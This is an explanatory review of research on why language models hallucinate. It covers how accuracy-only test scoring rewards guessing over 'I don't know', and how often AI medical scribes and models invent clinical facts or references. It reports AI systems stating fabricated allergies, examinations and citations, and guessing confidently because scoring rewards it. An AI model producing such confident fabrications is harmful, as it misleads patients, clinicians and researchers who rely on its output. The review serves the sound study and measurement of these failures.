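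The singleton theorem does not explain invented references, one of the best-known failures, because most paper titles appear many times, in indexes, on web pages and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) similarly connects hallucination to the efficient use of limited storage.

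The general bound still applies to a poor model, since a poor model also mislabels statements. The paper's example is the trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "was completely out of", its prediction doesn't depend on whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". If the two are equally common, it will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues also attribute hallucinations to errors in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

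### Tests that reward a guess

Later rounds of training reduce hallucination, but they don't eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of what remains to the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is how sure a model ought to be before it answers. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 at this threshold, which is a slip.)

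A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect these scores:

| | If it answers | If it says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary scoring** | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 | 0 |
| **Penalty of 3 points** | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | 0 |

Under ordinary scoring, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so even a model that is 1% sure gains by guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a model that is 75% sure can expect zero points from answering (0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0), the same as from abstaining, and a less confident model does better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

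Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added experiments in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

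The researchers then added a note to each question that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini had therefore scored lower at first because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions. By abstaining, it had lost about 6 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones.

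They also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain unless the two answers agreed. This simple safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), but it raised all their scores when each error lost one point (from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini). A developer who ranks versions by accuracy would therefore reject a change that makes the model more reliable. Without the safeguard, when the instructions set the penalty at 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

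This is good evidence about what accuracy scores reward, but weaker evidence about why finished models hallucinate, because the experiments did not train any models under different scoring rules. Developers don't choose between models on public test scores alone, and nobody outside the companies can easily see how much those scores affect the choice.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination isn't inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid it entirely by answering only the questions they cover and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound allows for this through δ. If the model in the enrolment example always abstained, while its training text always gave a number, δ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero. A model that abstains in this way imitates its training text less closely, which is why the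 theorem applies mainly to base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that no model will ever be 100% accurate, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

Xu and colleagues, among others, have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Their claim is disputed partly because their definition can count an abstention as a hallucination. Under a definition that accepts abstention, a model that always abstained would be safe but useless, so the harder problem is to get a model to abstain on the right questions.

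Miscalibration can also increase hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala argues that later training destroys calibration by treating "I don't know" as equal to an error, which encourages confident guesses. Although a model must be miscalibrated to avoid hallucinating about facts that follow no pattern, miscalibration does not show that a model has become more reliable.

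Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough that thousands could be trained. The models learned facts about films and predicted each item from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theory's bound allows the hallucination rate to be lower than that share because miscalibration also rose.

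Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned larger language models on invented biographies. Deliberately repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Developers usually do the opposite and remove duplicates from training text. However, the data were artificial, and the result may not hold for a model trained on much of the web.

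According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of Kalai and Vempala's bound no longer rules out a hallucination rate of zero once the training text is large enough. Under a further assumption, roughly that no unseen fact is far more probable than the rest, the bound does not depend on the size of the text. A calibrated model's hallucination rate is then about equal to the probability of meeting a fact that the training text lacks.

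*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an algorithm that sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings and has to produce new members of that set. If the set could be any infinite collection of whole numbers, an opponent who knows the algorithm can choose the collection and the order of the examples so that the algorithm never produces a correct answer. For more restricted families of sets, an algorithm can achieve some hallucination rates but not lower ones. These are worst-case results against a hostile opponent, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong about medicine.

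### Familiar names and missing facts

If a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, something inside it must determine when it abstains. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found patterns of internal activity that indicate whether a model recognises a name as one it can recall facts about. Strengthening or weakening these patterns could make the model refuse questions about things it recognised, or invent details about things it didn't. The researchers found the patterns in a base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that later training reused an existing mechanism.

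In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such a mechanism works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the model from "features", units of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used this approximation to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing the activity of features in the real model.

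The researchers' main example is a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays. When they had Haiku simply continue the text, it answered pickleball. In its usual role as an assistant, it replied that it could find no record of him. In that role, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow Haiku to answer. When the researchers switched on the "known entity" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

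This explains at least one natural hallucination. When Haiku was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had partly activated the known-entity features, which held back the refusal even though the model could not recall any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about a less well-known colleague. The mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, which does not reliably indicate whether the model holds the particular fact.

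A later forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found a similar limitation in a small Google model working in Arabic. The model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the mechanism worked the same way on this false belief as on correct ones.

Something similar could happen with a question about an obscure trial of a famous drug. Because the drug's name is familiar, the model may produce a plausible figure for the trial's unfamiliar results, though it would have declined to discuss an unknown compound. This extrapolates from a few prompts about athletes and researchers. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some of their interventions also failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. They also had to change the features by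 large amounts relative to their normal activity, which suggests they have found only part of the mechanism.

### When the source is in the prompt

None of this explains why a model would misreport a document it has been given. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such errors, because one could in principle check each statement against the source and discard those that fail. The singleton theorem doesn't apply, since the fact is in the prompt and the model doesn't need to recall it. There is less evidence on what causes these errors, and much of it comes from researchers who use models to extract data from study reports.

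Language models sometimes hallucinate because they are asked for information that the source doesn't contain. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review that now covers publications up to 2024, lists missing and implied information among the reported triggers of hallucination, along with numerical data and complex descriptions. In one study it covers, models made up numbers of participants. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* separates hallucinations that come from the model itself from those induced by a badly structured or misleading prompt. Hallucinations caused by a form that requires an entry belong to the second group.

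Suppose that a model is filling in a form that asks how many participants dropped out of a study, but the study's report doesn't include the number. The model gives "not reported" a probability of 60%, "12" a probability of 10%, and other numbers the remaining 30%. If the form accepts only numbers, the software discards "not reported" and rescales the other probabilities. The probability of "12" rises to 10/40, or 25%, and the model will always enter a number, even though "not reported" was correct and originally the most probable answer.

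A template for clinical notes can have a milder version of this effect. Findings follow the heading "Physical examination" much more often than a blank does. This may be why the note of the telephone consultation recorded an examination that never took place, although the finished note isn't enough to confirm this.

Models can also make false statements when the source conflicts with the training text, because both affect the probability of each next token. If a report describes an unusual dose of a common drug, the prompt raises the probability of the unusual number, while the training text raises that of the usual one. A reader cannot tell from the output which had the greater effect. The data-extraction review describes such a case, in which models fine-tuned on reports of randomised trials supplied details expected in a trial when they received reports of other kinds of study.

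Such a conflict can also produce a true statement. When summarising the invented migraine report, a model that had learned the right dose elsewhere might write 5 mg instead of the misprinted 50 mg. The summary would be true but unfaithful to the report. A reader could not tell whether the model had corrected a misprint or replaced a correct but surprising figure with a familiar one.

Long inputs make both problems worse. A patient's file can run to hundreds of pages, with the same blood test on many dates and a parent's illnesses next to the patient's own. For each statement in a summary, the model has to use the right line and ignore similar ones. If it misses that line, it may write whatever is typical of such patients, just as it might if the information were absent. When the model condenses text, it can also merge two sentences and join facts that the source keeps apart. This can happen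 even with the record of one short visit, as with the patient whose mould problem at home was reported as being at the workplace.

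## How often do AI-written patient notes contain invented facts?

Published estimates include 1.47% of sentences and 31.3% of notes. These figures are compatible because they measure different kinds of error in different units.

Invented facts in notes matter to research as well as to care, because a clinician's note is often the first written record of what happened to a patient. Trial staff call such first records source data. They copy values from the notes into the trial's own forms, and monitors later compare the forms with the notes. If an AI scribe has invented a blood-pressure reading, the form will match the note and the monitor will find nothing wrong. Such errors add to the mistakes people make when they extract data from records. Researchers who study thousands of existing records are even less able to catch invented facts, since they never met the patients and seldom have recordings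 to check.

### From sentences to notes

The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari and colleagues, all seven of whom list an affiliation with TORTUS, a London company that sells an AI scribe. They had an early-2024 version of GPT-4 write 450 notes from consultation transcripts, and 50 doctors shared the checking. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences and judged 84 of the 191 (44%) to be major. Fabrications were the most common of the four types, followed by negations.

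The severity labels reflect the needs of patient care. The doctors labelled an invented urgent referral to the emergency department as major and an invented instruction to continue Advil for pain as minor. In a trial of a new painkiller, the invented Advil instruction might be the more damaging error, because investigators need to know which other painkillers participants take.

A rate per sentence looks small partly because a note contains many sentences. These notes averaged about 29 (12,999 ÷ 450), so there were 0.42 hallucinations per note. If every sentence had the same independent chance of containing one, the share of notes with at least one would be

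1 − (1 − 0.0147)^28.9 ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. The same calculation for major hallucinations gives about 17%. However, errors may not fall independently. A poor recording or a confusing conversation could produce several in one note and leave more of the others clean. If every affected note had contained three hallucinations, only 14% of notes would have been affected.

The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and the doctors judged 286 of these omissions major. TORTUS states that hallucinations are less common than omissions but carry significantly more clinical risk. This holds per error, since 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations (0.64 per note against 0.19), so omissions may well have been the larger risk overall.

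### The same model with different prompts

The 1.47% is an average over 18 versions of the prompt and workflow, with about 25 notes for each. Asgari and colleagues were testing which versions worked best. One change cut the number of major hallucinations from 4 to 1, while another raised it from 4 to 25.

The fall could easily be due to chance. If two versions are equally prone to error and produce five major hallucinations between them, the split will be at least as uneven as 4 to 1 three times out of eight. The rise to 25 is much too large to be due to chance, unless a few very bad notes contained most of the errors. Twenty-five is about one major hallucination per note, and would be nearly a third of the 84 in the whole study.

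A hospital that knows which language model a scribe uses therefore does not know much about how often the scribe hallucinates. The vendor can also change the prompt in an update without changing the model. The paper concludes that better prompts and workflows brought major errors below the rates previously reported for human note-takers. The human rates come from other studies, so the comparison is weaker than if the same reviewers had judged both kinds of note.

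TORTUS points out that models have improved since early 2024 and probably make fewer errors now. That is plausible, but recent products still make many errors.

### Three products and the same consultations

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. Of these, 57 were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of them they included details that scribes tend to mishandle. One scribe produced two notes per consultation, in different formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

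AI models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes.

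The 31.3% figure includes notes with a failure of any kind, including omissions. About 63% of the findings were additions or wrong statements, 23% were omissions, and the rest were misplaced text or did not fit the scheme. Since 15.4% of notes had at least one omission, between 15.9% and 31.3% must have had some other failure. The share with a hallucination could be slightly lower, because misplaced text can be accurate.

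The researchers sorted most of the findings into 17 groups. These were the six largest:

| Failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | The note called a patient with an inaudible name "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. |
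| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice that followed from it. |
| Invented calendar date | 44 | 17 | Pain that "started yesterday" began "mid-morning on August 9, 2026" in the note. |
| History written as an examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone consultation produced physical findings. |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The patient still had to arrange a heart tracing, but the note said the clinic had performed it. |

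The aspirin error could directly harm the patient, because doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks and might withhold it from a patient with a recorded allergy. Other errors matter more to researchers than to the patient's own doctor. The AI reviewers rated only 2 of the 44 invented dates as highly important, but a study of how quickly patients get treatment depends on the date symptoms began.

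Some of these errors would be rarer in a hospital that connects its scribe to patient records, which would supply the name and sex. None of the products tested had access to such records. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. The products still filled gaps with invented details instead of leaving them blank, and could do the same wherever the record lacks the information.

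The share of affected notes was 21.3% for one product and 40.4% and 42.3% for the other two. Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because the product with the lowest rate received written transcripts, while the others processed audio and could therefore misrecognize spoken words such as drug names.

This 31.3% is close to the 35% estimated from Asgari's sentence rate, but mostly by coincidence. Asgari's doctors counted minor hallucinations and totaled omissions separately, while the AI reviewers discarded unimportant errors and included omissions. The newer study allows a rough check on whether errors occur independently. Its 618 findings include repeats, and one way of merging them leaves about 265 distinct errors, or 0.47 per note. If those had occurred independently, 37% of notes would have had at least one, rather than 31.3%, so the errors clustered only slightly. Another way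 of merging them leaves 352 to 529 errors, which would mean much more clustering.

The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI output needs checking. They didn't use the company's products for the counting, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings. But they withheld the scribes' names and the text of the notes, so outsiders can repeat the method but not verify each product's rate. Physicians also make unsupported entries, and the researchers had no clinician-written notes on the same consultations for comparison, so the study can't show whether scribes make patient records better or worse.

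### A stricter or gentler reviewer

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their result depended on the instructions they had given to the AI reviewers. They had the same model, Claude Opus 5, review 1,295 proposed errors from 115 of the notes again, using the same transcripts. This time they told it to uphold an error, even a minor or arguable one, if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

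| Reviewer and instructions | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards the proposed errors | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the new instructions, Claude Opus 5 upheld 902 proposed errors that it had previously rejected and reversed no decisions in the other direction. So the same notes can have a failure rate of about 28% or 97%, depending only on what the reviewer is told to count as a failure. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes under the strict instructions.

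Text under the wrong heading shows why the standard has such a large effect. The strict panel upheld only 4.3% of these errors, because the information is nearly always arguably somewhere in the note, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%, because a careful doctor would still want to move the text. The panel also rejected some omissions for the same reason. Of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined, 10 concerned facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who reads the whole note would find a penicillin allergy under the wrong heading, but a program that reads only the allergy section would miss it.

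Neither standard gives the true rate. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked small samples without knowing what the panel had decided. They upheld 32 of the 33 errors that the panel had accepted and all 13 that it had rejected. This suggests that the strict count misses many real errors, but clinicians may also tend to agree when shown a suspected error, since these two agreed with 45 of 46.

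People find far fewer errors without such help. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint by a vendor's staff, Bergman and colleagues (2026), in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes.

### Ontario's approved scribes

Government buyers have found similar problems. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from which doctors and hospitals could buy AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the agency had chosen them. Supply Ontario had sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals had assessed the resulting notes.

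The assessors found at least one kind of inaccuracy in the notes from all 20 approved vendors:

- Nine products fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes stated that there were "no masses found", although the recordings contained no discussion of masses.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one that the doctor had prescribed.
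- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of these did so in both.

The audit classifies the wrong drugs as incorrect information, but this report also counts them as hallucinations because the recording contradicts them. By that definition, at least 12 of the 20 products hallucinated. This count gives little indication of how often any one product errs. The nine products that fabricated information could have done so in as few as 9 of the 40 notes or as many as 18, depending on whether each did so in one or both of its notes. With only two recordings, a single unclear drug name could also have caused errors in many products.

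The test may also have been too easy on the vendors. They produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that, without a live demonstration, a vendor could have processed the recordings several times or altered the notes.

Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points available in the selection, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Vendors needed 371 points in total for approval but had no minimum to meet for accuracy, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy.

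The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario refused to increase the weights because, it said, its mandatory and scored criteria together already gave these matters appropriate weight. That reply is not very convincing for accuracy, because vendors could meet the mandatory criteria by declaring that their products complied. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It will also explore with vendors whether scribes can require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note.

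### Reports from working clinics

Simulated consultations may be shorter and tidier than real ones. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers notes of real visits at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians there used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts themselves. They reported hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). They rated the hallucination in nine drafts (2.5%) as a serious or imminent risk to the patient if nobody corrected it.

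The survey defined a hallucination as inaccurate information that nobody had discussed. It had a separate category for real information from the visit that the scribe misattributed or included by mistake, which affected 33 drafts (9.3%). One of these drafts recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Under this report's definition, that is also a hallucination because it contradicts the conversation. Between 11.5% and 20.8% of drafts had at least one of these two types of error, depending on how much the categories overlap.

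The true figure may be higher still, because the physicians judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and had volunteered to try the scribe. A physician is likely to notice an invented diagnosis of diabetes, but may not remember whether the patient denied having a cough. But the physicians also knew their patients and could recognise errors that a reviewer with only a transcript would miss.

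All these rates describe drafts before clinicians edit them for the record. The vendor's data for 960 of the notes suggest that this editing is often light. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Some of those unchanged drafts were no doubt correct, but these figures don't measure whether clinicians catch the errors in the others.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a much higher figure from a 16-week trial in an Australian hospital service, where 47% of the clinicians who answered a survey reported hallucinations. These included drug allergies, blood pressures, smoking status and details of an unrelated disease. The figure is easy to misread because only 43 of the 100 clinicians in the trial replied, so 47% represents about 20 people, and only about four of them said that hallucinations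 occurred frequently.

The 47% is a share of clinicians, not of notes, so it does not mean that nearly half the notes contained hallucinations. The clinicians used the scribe for 7,499 consultations, an average of 75 each. If 1% of notes had contained a hallucination, a clinician with 75 notes would have had a 53% chance of receiving at least one. The survey is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1% if clinicians noticed every hallucination, or with a much higher rate if they overlooked most of them. Before the trial, one senior clinician had compared 18 of the scribe's notes with transcripts and scored them for freedom from hallucination. The average was 4.83 out of 5, so the 18 notes lost about three points in total.

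Errors also occur when a model summarises an existing record instead of a conversation. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one such tool, Epic's IP Insights, in a group of seven hospitals. The researchers used an AI program to break 671 summaries into 40,452 pieces of information, and it flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

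This rate depends heavily on the program that did the checking. In a validation test, the program agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the pieces, but the test covered only five summaries. If it disagreed with physicians equally often elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9% if every disagreement was a false alarm, or nearer 15% if every one was a missed hallucination.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so Yesil Science somewhat overstates the problem when it accuses the tool of ignoring the rest of the record. But when the researchers had the tool produce a summary a second time, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two research assistants using it to decide whether the same patient was eligible for a trial could therefore get different information.

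Language models can be especially prone to inventing numbers. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a nursing system in Taiwan. During testing, its model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers rewrote the prompts and required nurses to confirm each note, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. The system now displays vital signs directly from the record, and the model handles only narrative text such as examination reports.

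### What a rate has to state

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without its unit, the source evidence, the standard for counting an error and the identity of the reviewer. The studies above differ on all four:

| Study | Unit | Source evidence | What counted | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence | Transcript | Any statement without support | Doctors | 1.47% |
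| Fox and colleagues | Note | Transcript | Any important failure, including omissions | AI models | 31.3% |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Product | Two simulated recordings | Fabricated information | Medical professionals | 9 of 20 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Note | Physician's memory | Inaccurate information that nobody discussed | Treating physician | 11.5% |
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | Clinician surveyed | Clinician's own experience | Any hallucination noticed during the trial | Clinicians | 47% |
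| Bodanki and colleagues, as described by Yesil Science | Piece of information | Patient record | Any piece flagged as a hallucination | AI program | 11.79% |

Bodanki's result implies about seven hallucinations in an average summary, whereas most of the drafts in Taylor's study had none, even though the two teams' reported rates are almost the same. Reviews that quote such rates side by side can therefore mislead. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The 1.47% is Asgari's rate per sentence, which is about 35% when converted to a rate per note.

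Two rates measured with the same method are not necessarily comparable. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* used Asgari's framework at a Japanese hospital, but cautions against comparing its numbers directly with Asgari's. The hospital's model summarised Japanese rehabilitation records, while Asgari's summarised English conversations.

Studies should describe their reviewers more fully than they usually do. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Yang and Ko examined 71 health-care studies in which people judged the output of language models. The panels generally had five or fewer members, and many used scales the researchers had devised themselves. A few generous or severe reviewers in such a study could considerably shift the measured rate of invented facts.

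The product's date and version also matter, because changing the prompt substantially altered the results in Asgari's experiments. Buyers may have trouble finding these details. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of their three scribes and could only record when each one wrote its notes.

Researchers who plan to use the notes as data usually need a narrower figure than any of these. Those studying penicillin allergy, for example, need to know how many of the recorded allergies are false and how many real ones are missing. An AI scribe could have a low hallucination rate per sentence and still record many false allergies and miss many real ones, because a typical note has only a line or two about allergies.

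## How often do models invent references, and how many reach the medical literature?

Language models without search still invent many of the papers they cite. Models that can search rarely invent papers, but they often cite real ones that don't support the claims they are cited for. Estimates of the share of references in biomedical papers that were invented range from about one in 7,700 to one in 370 for the second half of 2025.

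### References from memory

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested references in neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with brain injuries and strokes. They asked each of three models for ten references on each of ten topics, 300 in all. They used the ordinary paid web versions with search switched off, so the models had only what they had learned in training. The prompt asked for papers from 2020 or later and told the models not to invent any. Two specialists looked up each reference without knowing which model had written it and scored it from 0 to 3.

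| Score | Meaning | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.3 | Grok-4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accurate | 77 | 31 | 27 | 135 |
| 1 | Small slip, such as a misspelt author or wrong page | 13 | 25 | 7 | 45 |
| 2 | Wrong title, author, journal or year | 2 | 17 | 16 | 35 |
| 3 | No such publication | 8 | 27 | 50 | 85 |

Overall, 55.0% of the references were inaccurate and 28.3% were completely fabricated. Seifi and Seyfi count any reference that scores above 0 as a hallucination, so their 55.0% includes 45 references that a reader could probably still find.

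The models differed widely, but each answered only once per topic, and references from the same answer tended to be accurate or inaccurate together. For example, Grok-4's ten references on raised pressure in the skull were all accurate, but all ten were wrong on each of two other topics. After accounting for this clustering, the researchers could not rule out chance as the reason Grok-4 fabricated more references than GPT-5.3.

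The task was also hard because the prompt demanded exactly ten references, which discouraged models from abstaining, and some papers from 2020 or later may have appeared after a model's training ended. The fabrication rate also seemed to depend on the subject. Only 2 of 30 references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage were fabricated, compared with 15 of 30 on monitoring the injured brain with several instruments at once. Seifi and Seyfi suggest that models do better on subjects with large, well-known trials, but they noticed this pattern only after seeing the results.

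Fabricated references lacked an identifier, the number that leads to a paper's record, more often than other references did (54.1% versus 26.0%). The researchers think a missing identifier may partly signal a model's uncertainty, but some of the gap comes from combining the three models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote most of the accurate references and nearly always gave an identifier, even for its eight fabrications. For Grok-4 alone, the figures work out at 60% and 48%, a much smaller gap. Having an identifier also doesn't prove that a reference is real, since 42.4% of the fabrications had a wrong or broken one and three had one that the reviewers scored as working.

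Earlier models could be even worse. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) reported hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4, 39.6% for GPT-3.5 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. These figures, like those from neurocritical care, are weak evidence about how a model performs when it can look papers up.

### With search switched on

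A model with web search can copy a reference instead of recalling it. In a preprint from August 2026, Shin, Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 review articles on cardiology with web search on. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that the researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's.

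Only 0.6% of these problems were pure fabrications, or no more than about 14 invented papers among the 8,050 references. In 77% of the problem cases, the reference had a valid PubMed identifier that belonged to a different article. Such a reference can still have the right title, so this isn't quite the same fault as citing real papers for claims they don't contain, which is how Yesil Science describes the new threat. The difference in errors between topics narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.052), which is poor evidence for Yesil Science's conclusion that popular topics are just as prone to errors as niche ones.

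Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, found a similar pattern with AI agents that could query ten biomedical databases. The agents worked on unsettled research questions, so they could not reproduce a known answer and its source. Of their 4,863 citations, only 0.7% led to no paper. An AI judge classified 15.9% of the rest as pointing to a paper that did not support the claim, while a judge from a different model family classified 10.6% this way. Jeong has not yet compared either judge's classifications with those of medical experts.

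One agent wrote that a Covid vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease and gave a PubMed identifier. The identifier belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The 91% figure was roughly correct, and the agent had named the right trial in its text, so a reader who knew the field could have found the source. A program that collects identifiers would have stored the eye study instead.

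Products built for medicine can avoid inventing papers altogether. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to real clinical questions at an Israeli hospital. Physicians rated answers from GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical product that draws on published research. In a second stage, they also rated answers by human researchers, without knowing who or what had written each answer. A separate researcher checked the citations.

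In that study, 65% of o1's citations did not exist, while OpenEvidence invented none of the 542 papers it cited. The three products cited 298 papers that could not be found, and o1 probably cited nearly all of them, since 65% of its 441 citations is 287. The physicians' satisfaction did not correspond to the quality of the citations. GPT-4o and o1 are now old models. The products also differ in more than their access to the literature, so the study can't show how much search contributed.

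*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* also found no fabrications among OpenEvidence's 47 citations about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 citations, but 34 of them mentioned guidelines too vaguely to identify a document. A model can therefore have a low fabrication rate because it rarely cites a specific paper. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 citations and another 20 were just as vague, so 13 of the 19 specific papers it named did not exist.

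Even systems designed to write whole medical research papers invent references, and their rates also vary. A peer review of *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* gives hallucination rates from 2.9% to 36.8% for six of them.

### Does the paper support the claim?

Many studies check only the bibliographic details of a reference. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared citations about orthopaedic guidelines with their PubMed records and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. The paper calls this an upper bound on how reliable the citations are, because a reference with correct details can still be irrelevant to the claim.

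Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, often cite pages that don't support their statements. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and used a classifier to compare the overviews' statements with the pages they cited. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

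That estimate includes a correction because the classifier was too strict. When people checked 100 statements, they disagreed with it on 19, and in 16 of those cases they found support that it had missed. The researchers could score only about half of all the statements. The unscored ones included factual claims with no citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements.

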